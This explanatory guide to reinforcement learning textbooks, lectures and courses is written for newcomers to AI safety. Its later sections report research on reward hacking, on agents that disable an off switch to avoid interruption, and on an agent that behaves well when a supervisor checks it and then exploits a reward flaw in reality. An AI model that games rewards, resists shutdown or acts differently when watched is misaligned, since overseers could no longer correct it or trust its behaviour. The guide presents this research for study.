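# Reinforcement learning primers for people entering AI safety

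## What reinforcement learning is and why safety learners study it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, using a numerical score, or reward, for its actions. In supervised learning, the more familiar method, people supply examples with the correct answer attached. An RL system instead tries an action and receives a score, and an algorithm makes the actions that scored well more likely. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the field by its trial-and-error search and by rewards that can arrive long after the actions that earned them. RL also has a dilemma that supervised learning lacks, because a system should repeat what has worked to score well but can only discover what works by trying new actions. Researchers have used RL to play Go and Atari games, to control robots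 and, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, to train language models on a very large scale.

The link between RL and AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course, in November 2018 because people kept asking how to start contributing to AI safety. OpenAI expected deep learning, and particularly deep RL (RL that uses neural networks), to play a central role in powerful AI, so safety methods would have to work with it. RL did become central, but mostly in training language models, while the older courses teach it through simulated robots and games. How much of that older teaching carries over depends on the vocabulary, which this section covers first.

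### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto's recycling robot example is small enough to work through by hand. The robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its *state* is its battery charge, either high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, to go back and recharge. The *reward* is 1 for each can, and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. RL researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything it cannot change at will the *environment*, so the battery belongs to the environment even though it is inside the robot. At each step, the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment produces a reward and a new state.

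A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the robot is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Sutton and Barto use letters for the quantities in this example, so we need to choose numbers to see how good the policy is. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Suppose also that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery runs it flat half the time, in which case the robot collects nothing.

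The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with a *discount*, a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it comes. At γ = 0.9, a can one step later counts as 0.9 of a can, and a can ten steps later as about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. It also changes which behavior is best. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. On a low battery, waiting earns a reward of 1, recharging earns 0 and searching averages −0.5, so a robot trained that way would wait forever.

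A *value function* gives the return to expect from a state under a given policy. For the search-and-recharge policy at γ = 0.9, the two values depend on each other:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Each line sets the value of a state equal to the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. These are called *Bellman equations*, and solving this pair gives about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. Waiting forever on a low battery would be worth only 10, so recharging is the better move even though it earns no immediate reward, which is why we track values as well as rewards. Real problems have far too many states to solve this way, so algorithms estimate values from experience. A network that learns these estimates alongside the policy is called a *critic*.

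The *advantage* of an action is how much higher its expected return is than the policy's average in that state. If the robot searches once on a low battery and then goes back to its policy, its expected return is 11.3, against 12.4 for the policy itself, so the advantage is −1.1. Waiting once on a low battery has an advantage of −0.2, and the advantage of waiting once on a high battery is also negative. No change of action helps in either state, so this policy is the best one for these numbers.

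A *Markov decision process* ties all this together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a requirement on how one describes the state. If an old battery drained faster than a new one, for example, the state would have to include the battery's age.

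### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

With those terms, the goal of RL fits on one line:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

Here π (pi) is the policy, γ is the discount factor, and r₀, r₁, ..., r_T are the rewards at each step from the first to the final step T. E stands for the expected value, an average over all possible *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions), weighted by their probability. J(π) is the *expected return*, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the chapter of key concepts in Spinning Up, gives the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action taken, and the environment's probability for each move to a new state. Training changes only the policy's probabilities.

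Notation differs slightly between resources. For example, Sutton and Barto number the reward for an action one step later than OpenAI does. In practice, deep RL researchers often try to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards and use the discount only when they estimate values.

One way to raise J is to learn values and derive the policy from them. *Q-learning* estimates the return that each action in each state would bring if the agent acted optimally from then on, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN, the program that learned Atari games and did much to launch deep RL, works this way. *Policy-gradient* methods instead represent the policy directly and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of actions in proportion to their advantage. The best known is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. OpenAI's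 *Part 2*, the course's overview of algorithms, describes direct policy optimization as more stable because it optimizes what one actually wants. Q-learning is less direct and fails in more ways, but it needs less data when it works.

The difference in data comes from what each method can reuse. Training is *on-policy* when every update uses only data that the current policy generated. Policy optimization nearly always works this way. Training is *off-policy* when updates can use data from another policy, such as last week's logs from the robot. Q-learning can do this. Other off-policy methods correct for the mismatch by weighting each return by how much more likely the new policy was than the old one to take the same actions. People who train language models use the term more loosely. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* note that "on-policy" there can mean text from an earlier checkpoint of the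 same model. The word "model" can also cause confusion. In classical RL, a model predicts how the environment will respond, and "model-free" methods do without one, even when the policy they train is a language model.

### What safety learners go on to read about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), usually called the RLHF Book, describes the three steps that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, using about 10,000 mostly human-written examples. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the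 gap between two scores determines the predicted probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means about 73% for the higher-scoring answer. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. The third step is the RL itself, which used 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. To follow this, a reader needs to know what policies, rewards and advantages are, and roughly how policy gradients work. Discounting and state transitions matter much less, because the prompt is the state, the whole answer usually counts as one action, and the episode then ends.

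RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. It is the main RL method behind *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20, where the checker extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs unit tests. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model toward the correct ones and repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. RLVR uses policy gradient algorithms, as RLHF does, so readers need the same background for both, but for RLVR they also need to get used to examining exactly what the checker tests.

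Lambert (2026) compared these methods with classical RL in a March talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The table follows that comparison, but its row on starting points comes from Lambert's book.

| | Classical RL | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | The environment | Reward model (a proxy) | A checking program |
| Starting policy | Usually random | Pretrained language model | Pretrained language model |
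| Actions lead to new states | Yes | No | No |
| Reward arrives | Per step | Per answer | Per answer |
| Main difficulty | Exploring while exploiting | Over-optimizing the proxy | Generalizing to other tasks |
| Example | Balancing a pole on a cart | Chat style | Mathematics |

*Reward hacking* is the umbrella term for cases where a high score doesn't reflect what the designers intended. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The recycling robot can go wrong in the same way. Without the −3 for a rescue, the advantage of searching on a low battery rises from −1.1 to +0.4, so the best policy is to search until the battery dies and let the office staff carry the robot home. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

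Over-optimization can still happen when answers are checkable. Lambert describes the RLVR reward as exact and regards models as robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, but one of the book's examples suggests some caution. It tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs, and nonsense for every other, would earn full reward. The reward accurately reflects whether a program passes the tests, but passing them is only a proxy for computing the function correctly.

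Reward hacking also covers tampering with the reward itself, for example when an agent with access to files edits the script that grades it. The classical framework helps less with tampering than with specification gaming, because only tampering breaks one of its assumptions. Sutton and Barto define the computation of reward as external to the agent, since it sets the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Readers of the reward hacking literature therefore need less algebra than for RLHF, but they need to understand clearly the difference between the reward, the return and what the designers wanted.

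### How RL came back to the center

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake in which RL was only the cherry on top. RL's standing rose when OpenAI credited RLHF for ChatGPT, but according to Lambert's RLHF Book, many companies in 2023 doubted they needed RLHF at all, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Through 2024 most open models relied on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or RL loop.

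OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, changed the direction of the field by showing that companies could scale up RL as they already did pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. Its scores rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power spent on RL training or on reasoning while answering. That fall, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 project gave RLVR its name, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a documented training method. Lambert's table of notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 lists 26.

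The idea of rewarding correct answers is about as old as RL. Lambert, drawing on several groups' experience, attributes the delay to language models not being good enough before about 2024. That makes sense, because the method can only reinforce correct answers if the model sometimes produces them.

The amount of computing used for RL has grown quickly. R1's RL stage took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. Later in 2025, the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1 with RL for about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and the model's scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

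By 2026 developers were combining these methods over many rounds. RLHF remains in use, though Lambert sees it evolving more slowly and getting less of the industry's attention. The newer work is on agents, where a model runs a command, reads the result and acts again, for many turns. The "No" in the table's row on new states doesn't apply to agents, because their actions affect what they see next. The reward may also come only at the end, so the long episodes and delayed rewards that older courses focus on matter again for language models.

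Learners already mix the two generations of material. The newsletter writer Cameron Wolfe, in a primer on RL for language models, credits Sutton and Barto, Spinning Up and the RLHF Book together. These are the main resources, by date:

- 1998, second edition 2018: *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto, a textbook with a free PDF.
- 2015: David Silver's ten lectures at University College London, which DeepMind presents as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with David Silver* (2020).
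- 2018: Spinning Up in Deep RL, OpenAI's course of short essays, a reading list and code, with a PyTorch version from January 2020.
- 2021: thirteen lectures from DeepMind and University College London, opened by van Hasselt (2021), in *DeepMind x UCL RL Lecture Series*.
- 2022: Hugging Face's Deep Reinforcement Learning Course, a free online course with coding exercises.
- 2022: the journal paper on CleanRL, a code library that keeps each algorithm in a single file.
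- 2025: the RLHF Book, which Lambert began in May 2024, with a print edition in July 2026 and the latest online revision on December 1, 2026.

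## Sutton and Barto's textbook

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began working on RL in 1979 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, when few researchers were studying systems that learn by maximizing a signal from their environment. The second edition of their textbook, published in 2018, is about twice as long as the first. They list no later edition on the book's home page.

### How the book is organized

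Chapters 2 to 8 cover problems small enough for the values to fit in a table, with one value for each state or for each action in each state. For example, the recycling robot needs a table of five action values, two for a high battery and three for a low one. Chapters 9 to 13 replace the table with *function approximation*, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, estimates the values. The formula can generalize to states the agent has never visited. The remaining chapters cover psychology, neuroscience, case studies such as Atari and Go, and open problems.

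Sutton and Barto begin with tabular methods because the core ideas are simplest there. As a result, policy gradients, the methods used to train language models, don't come up until chapter 13, which takes up 18 of the book's 480 pages. The chapter covers REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and actor–critic methods, but it has no section on PPO. Neural networks get about five pages in chapter 9. The preface recommends the first ten chapters, in order, for a one-semester course, so a student who follows that plan won't reach policy gradients.

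The book has many exercises, but Sutton and Barto don't publish the answers. Readers who send in their own solutions for a chapter get the official ones back, although the official set is incomplete, according to the home page. The policy goes back to the first edition. In *RL FAQ*, Sutton (2010) offered teachers a manual with answers to all the non-programming exercises, while people studying alone could get answers one chapter at a time after doing the exercises.

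Someone studying alone therefore has to check most of their own work. The GitHub user vojtamolda, who posted answers online, disliked the policy at first but later called it "a brilliant decision", because a reader without answers has to think of other ways to test an idea. Another collection on GitHub includes code for almost all the book's examples, but its solutions are not guaranteed to be correct. The programming exercises are probably the best ones to do alone, because many extend examples whose results appear in the book, so a reader can first check their code against those results.

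### Learning a guess from a guess

Sutton and Barto consider chapter 6 the most important in the book. Its subject is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which updates an estimate as soon as the next step is known instead of waiting for the final outcome. The simplest version is:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the current state, R is the reward for the next step, S′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The step size α (alpha) sets how far each update moves the estimate. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one.

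The book's example is a drive home from work. The value of a state is the number of minutes still to go, and the reward is the number of minutes that pass. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10, so the earlier estimate should have been nearer 20. With a step size of ½, TD learning raises that estimate from 15 to 17.5 right away. A *Monte Carlo* method updates it only after the driver gets home. The drive from the highway took 23 minutes, so the method raises the estimate from 15 to 19.

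TD learning relies on a second estimate that may be wrong, so Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess". It usually learns faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks with randomness, though as of 2018 nobody had proved that it must. The choice between the two matters less in RLHF, because each episode is only one answer long. Some methods for language models use only the final reward, while PPO normally trains a critic and uses TD errors.

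### Cliff walking

To choose actions, an agent needs a value for each action as well as each state. Q(S, A) stands for the return to expect after taking action A in state S. SARSA and Q-learning both learn these values with TD updates:

SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

SARSA is named for the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. It uses the value of the action the agent actually takes in the next state, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it.

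The book compares the two algorithms on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1, but stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. To explore, both algorithms pick an action at random 10% of the time, and otherwise they take the action with the highest estimate.

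Suppose the agent is on the edge and its estimate for moving right is −10. It moves right and gets a reward of −1. In the new square the best action is worth −8, but the agent happens to explore and picks the step down into the cliff, worth −100. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, the new estimates for the move right are:

Q-learning: −10 + 0.1 × [−1 − 8 + 10] = −9.9

SARSA: −10 + 0.1 × [−1 − 100 + 10] = −19.1

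Q-learning assumes the agent will act as well as possible from the next square onward, so the fall lowers the value of stepping down but not the value of the move that brought the agent to that square. SARSA lowers both, because its update uses the action the agent actually took next.

A SARSA update this large is unusual because the agent steps down only 2.5% of the time. If the other two moves in the new square are worth −10 each, SARSA's updates move the estimate to −10.14 on average, compared with −9.9 for Q-learning. Expected Sarsa, a variant in the same chapter, calculates this average directly, so its updates are less noisy.

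Over many episodes, these differences lead SARSA to learn a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid, because squares near the edge are worse for an agent that sometimes moves at random. Q-learning learns the shortest route and sometimes falls off. Each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall, which adds up to about 22% over ten steps. Q-learning therefore earns less reward during training, even though its policy is better for an agent that has stopped exploring. If the agent gradually explores less, both algorithms end up with the shortest route.

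Using the maximum also makes Q-learning overestimate the value of actions. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 2.5. Sutton and Barto describe a remedy from Hado van Hasselt, *double learning*, which keeps two separate estimates and uses one to pick the best action and the other to value it. The same effect occurs in RLHF, because picking the answer that a reward model scores highest partly selects for the reward model's errors.

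### What readers from AI safety thought of it

Readers from AI safety have disagreed about how much of the book is worth their time. In 2018, one of them reviewed a nearly complete draft of the second edition, chapter by chapter. The reviewer liked it overall but found most of the exercises either too easy or too much work to program. The reviewer's favorite part was the first half of chapter 12, on *eligibility traces*, which spread credit for a reward over recently visited states, with less for those visited longer ago.

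By 2020 the same reader still considered the book the best RL textbook they had read, but was now much more critical of it. They found it superficial and dated even for 2018, and said it had almost nothing on deep RL. They thought too much of it covered older techniques, such as SARSA and eligibility traces, that rarely came up in their later reading. Another learner in that discussion had spent a long time on action values before discovering that much recent work used policy gradients instead.

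The complaint about deep RL seems fair, because the book spends few pages on neural networks and policy gradients. The complaint about eligibility traces is weaker, because PPO usually calculates advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which uses the same kind of exponential decay to combine estimates over different numbers of steps.

In 2023 another commenter argued that people should at least read about SARSA, because it behaves very differently from Q-learning on safety questions such as whether an agent would manipulate its overseers to avoid being switched off. Readers can check that claim against two papers.

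### Does the algorithm affect whether an agent resists shutdown?

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn a bigger reward by carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot has more reason to stay inside, which its designers didn't want.

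They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's policy rather than an event in its environment. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents and describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

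Q-learning has this property for the same reason that it learns the path along the cliff edge. Its update uses the best next action, so an override affects the earlier estimate no more than an exploratory step does. SARSA's update uses the action taken next, even if that action was an override. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the effect with an example that uses a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying put, or 1 per step on a route through a place where a person may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the override happens at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

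The fix for SARSA is small. When someone overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias too.

Their proofs for both algorithms need strong conditions. The problem must have a finite number of states, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions must also sometimes fail, though less and less often, so that exploration can continue. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily have the same property. This gap is important for anyone interested in language models, which are often trained with policy gradients, a type of policy search.

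Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a wider range of cases in which an agent carries out a different action from the one its policy chose. The agent observes its current state but not the override when it decides, which *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit by redrawing their diagram. Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning with two versions of SARSA. Empirical SARSA updates on the next action the agent carried out, while virtual SARSA updates on one drawn from the policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's fix. They also tested evolution strategies, which search for policies with a high total reward and ignore what happens at each step.

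They ran three tests:

- In the off-switch test, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the switch.
- In the whisky test, a bottle on the path gives a small reward, but drinking it makes many of the agent's later moves random.
- In the oversight test, the agent does a task either in a simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3.

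| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality |

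The first two columns of results come from the same property, since an algorithm that ignores overrides leaves the off switch alone but also ignores the effects of the whisky. In the oversight test, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the behavior in the table. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to look cooperative only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behavior makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The result complicates the book's opening definition of RL as learning to maximize a reward signal, since three of the four algorithms earned less reward than they could have.

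The 2023 commenter was therefore right that Q-learning and ordinary SARSA differ over shutdown, but the textbook distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't fully explain why. Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original off-switch and whisky tests in 2017, thought it did. However, Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends on whether the algorithm's objective takes the overrides into account.

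The commenter also wondered what this means for language models. Neither paper tests PPO, but policy gradients reinforce whatever came before a high return, and an interruption usually lowers the return. If a model happened to do something that prevented an interruption, training would probably make it more likely to do so again. In that respect policy gradients look more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning. This mainly concerns agents that act over many steps, since a model rewarded for a single answer has no later steps to interrupt.

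### Reward design and AI risk in the last chapter

The book's final chapter has a three-page section on designing reward signals and a slightly longer one on the future of AI. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent may be unable to achieve its designer's goal no matter what reward signal it gets. They acknowledge warnings that AI could threaten society and even humanity, and agree that the safety of RL applications needs careful attention. They also quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's advice that people should see themselves as designers of the future and not just spectators.

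Sutton and Barto are fairly calm about the hazards of RL, which they argue are not completely different from those engineers have already managed in optimization and control. The 2018 reviewer was glad to see the subject covered but doubted this comparison, because people would need extremely high confidence in a truly advanced AI before turning it on. The oversight test somewhat supports that doubt. Engineers normally test a controller before relying on it, but the policy that evolution strategies found would pass the supervisor's test and then misbehave in reality.

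### A route for readers interested in language models

People entering AI safety can skip most of the book. Gerstner assigns only sections 1.1–1.4, 2.1–2.6, 3.1–3.5 and 6.4 for *Reinforcement Learning and SARSA*, a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL. This selection is a good start, but it omits two short sections of chapter 2 that are especially relevant to language models.

Chapter 2 covers *bandits*, problems in which the agent makes one choice and gets its reward immediately, with no later consequences. Section 2.9 introduces *contextual bandits*, where the best choice depends on the situation. RLHF mostly has this form, with the prompt as the situation. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a McGill University lecture based on the chapter, lists large language models among recent applications of bandits.

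Section 2.8 contains what is really a small policy-gradient method. The agent keeps a numerical preference H for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities. After taking action A and getting reward R, it updates that action's preference:

H(A) ← H(A) + α(R − R̄)(1 − π(A))

R̄ is the average reward so far, and π(A) is the probability of the action. Suppose there are two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, and the average reward is 0.5. If the model picks one and receives a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises that answer's preference by 0.025 and lowers the other's by the same amount. The probability of the successful answer rises to about 51.2%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, also compares each reward with an average, but uses the average over several answers to the same prompt.

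The route below comes to about 80 pages.

| Sections | Subject | Use for language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.4 | The RL problem | Basic vocabulary |
| 2.1–2.4, 2.8–2.9 | Bandits | The simplest version of RLHF |
| 3.1–3.5 | States, returns and values | Agents that act over many turns |
| 5.1, 5.5 | Monte Carlo methods and importance sampling | Learning from one final reward, and correcting for data from an older policy |
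| 6.1, 6.4–6.5, 6.7 | TD learning, SARSA and Q-learning | Critics, and the research on interruptions |
| 9.1–9.3 | Function approximation | Critics that are neural networks |
| 13.1–13.5 | Policy gradients | The basis of PPO and GRPO |
| 17.4, 17.6 | Reward design and the future of AI | Background for reward hacking |

Chapter 13 deserves the most time, and readers should work through its derivations by hand. Chapters 7 and 12 can wait until a reader wants to write PPO from scratch and needs to understand how it combines estimates over several steps. Chapter 11 is useful mainly for deep Q-learning, because it explains why combining function approximation, TD updates and off-policy data can make training unstable.

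## David Silver's lectures and other university courses

A reader who finds the textbook slow can learn much of the same material from video lectures. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, taught RL at University College London in 2015 and put ten lectures online. The first, *RL Course by David Silver* (2015), had about 1.5 million views by 2024. Silver's lectures and examples stay quite close to Sutton and Barto, as Årzén noted in *Study Circle in Reinforcement Learning*, the plan for a Lund University group that discussed one lecture per meeting. The main difference is that the lectures move faster. Classes lasted an hour and a half, according to the slides for *Lecture 1*, so a viewer reaches policy gradients, which the book covers in chapter 13, after about nine hours, in lecture 7.

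### The ten lectures

In Lecture 1, Silver introduces the RL problem and discusses in detail what counts as a state. In his example, a rat gets an electric shock after one sequence of lights, bells and lever presses, and cheese after another. A third sequence ends with the same events in the same order as the first, but contains the same number of each event as the second. The rat should expect a shock if its state records the order of recent events, and cheese if it records the counts. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their state is the whole text so far, but the problem returns when an agent summarizes old messages to save space.

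Lecture 2 covers Markov decision processes, using a student's day at university as an example. Lecture 3 covers dynamic programming, a way to calculate values when the agent knows the environment's rules. The method works out the value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats.

Lectures 4 and 5 drop the assumption that the agent knows the rules, and teach Monte Carlo methods, TD learning, SARSA and Q-learning. Lecture 6 covers function approximation and DQN, the Atari program, which needed two tricks to keep training stable. DQN stores past steps and trains on a random sample of them, because consecutive steps are too similar. It also calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, frozen for a few thousand steps, so that the targets don't shift with every update. A viewer's *Lecture notes on Reinforcement Learning* from 2018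 record a caution that training has basically no guarantee of making progress when an agent uses function approximation to choose actions.

Lecture 7 is the most important for language models. It covers REINFORCE and actor–critic methods, which use a critic to make the updates less noisy. Silver also explains why a policy might need to be random. Suppose two squares in a maze look identical, but the treasure is to the right of one and to the left of the other. An agent that always makes the same move in both can get stuck, while one that picks left or right at random soon finds the treasure.

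The last three lectures cover planning, exploration and games. In lecture 8, the agent learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated with that model, so it needs less real data. Lecture 9 covers "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which means trying actions of uncertain value because they might turn out to be the best. Lecture 10 adds the most to the textbook because it deals with opponents. In self-play, the agent improves by playing against copies of itself, and the goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Silver's method for game programs combined self-play, TD learning and search with a value function that was often a weighted sum of features. AlphaGo soon got much better results from this approach by using deep networks.

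The lectures date from 2015, before PPO (2017), soft actor-critic (2018), Direct Preference Optimization (2023) and GRPO (2024). They still prepare viewers for PPO because it is an actor–critic method. A viewer who understands lecture 7 only has to learn how PPO limits each update.

The lack of practice is a bigger weakness. The 2015 students had an assignment, Easy21, in which they programmed Monte Carlo control, SARSA with eligibility traces and linear function approximation for a variant of blackjack. Outsiders can still do it, and some have published their code. One of them, Toledo, who wrote *Easy21RL*, didn't attend the course and used another person's solution to fix small mistakes. But the assignment doesn't cover policy gradients. Årzén sent the Lund group to a GitHub repository with exercises and solutions for both Silver's course and the textbook, and that repository is probably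 the best option for someone working alone.

### Courses with assignments

Sergey Levine's CS 285 at Berkeley starts with deep RL, which is where Silver's lectures become difficult. csdiy.wiki's *CS285*, a self-study guide, puts the workload at 80 hours. Levine recorded the lectures for students to watch before class, so the videos contain all the material. In the five programming assignments, students complete a partly written program, compare methods and usually write a report. In November 2025, the newest homework listed on the course's GitHub account, berkeleydeeprlcourse, was from fall 2023. In *Q&A 1*, Lambert (2026) recommends the same edition alongside Silver's lectures. That edition came out before reasoning models, so it doesn't cover how developers train them.

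Of Stanford's two courses, CS234, taught by Emma Brunskill, is the more general introduction. The draft schedule in Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* (2026) has one session on RLHF and offline RL (learning from a fixed set of past data) and another on alignment and the impacts of AI. In *Lecture 8*, Brunskill (2026) promised "RLHF and maybe DPO" (Direct Preference Optimization) after imitation learning, so language-model methods are a small part of the course. Students do practice them in the third assignment, where they train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with both RLHF and DPO. In an earlier version, they first designed a reward by hand, which is a good way to see why someone would want to learn one from people's preferences instead.

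Stanford's CS224R, taught by Chelsea Finn, concentrates on deep RL for robots and language models. Language models got two of the 18 lectures in *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one on preferences and one on reasoning, and two of 17 in *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They have a larger place in the course than their share of lectures, because the project is worth 35% of the 2026 grade and its default option is to build a basic RL setup for a language model and then improve it. The homework is more traditional. In *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 2* (2026), students program Q-learning on a grid and then train a simulated robot arm to pick up a tool and hammer in a nail, with a reward of 1 given only for finishing.

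DeepMind's 2021 lecture series with University College London is the closest thing to an update of Silver's course. It adds more theory on dynamic programming and more deep RL, but nothing on language models, judging by the slide titles collected in yjavaherian's *deepmind-x-ucl-rl*.

| Course | Newest videos open to outsiders | Public homework | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2015 | Easy21 | None |
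| CS 285 | 2023 | Five programming assignments | Predates reasoning models |
| CS234 | 2024 | Assignment handouts | Part of one session in 2026, plus one on alignment |
| CS224R | 2025 | Handouts and code, up to 2026 | Two lectures a year, and the default project |
| DeepMind and UCL | 2021 | None, only slides | None |

People who aren't enrolled in the two Stanford courses can't get their work graded, because both courses collect it through Gradescope, an online service for enrolled students. Both also forbid students from posting their solutions. Someone studying at home can run the CS224R code and see whether the robot hammers in the nail, but has nobody to check the written answers. For the language-model project, Stanford posts reports from earlier students, which show what a good result looks like.

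### Control as inference

"Control as Inference", a topic listed in *CS285*, a student's notes on Levine's course, reappears almost unchanged in RLHF. RL normally involves searching for the actions that will earn the most reward. In control as inference, we instead assume that the agent succeeded and work out which actions it probably took.

This calculation needs two ingredients. The first is a *reference policy*, π_ref, which gives the probability of each action before we know anything about success. The second is a rule that makes success more likely when the reward is higher, and the usual choice is to make it proportional to exp(r/β). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given success. For a single choice, such as one answer to a prompt, it is:

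π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same policy also maximizes this objective:

E[r(a)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and B's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives B about 40% of the time. With β = 0.25, it gives B about 93% of the time. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the best policy always gives B.

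Robotics researchers often use a reference that treats all actions as equally likely. The penalty then becomes a bonus for acting randomly, which helps the agent explore. Soft actor-critic works this way, and *CS 224R* (Liu, 2026), a set of student notes, covers it. In RLHF the reference is the language model as it was before RL, so the penalty keeps the model close to the way it already writes. *Post-training (cont'd)* (Vu, 2026) explains that this is necessary because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

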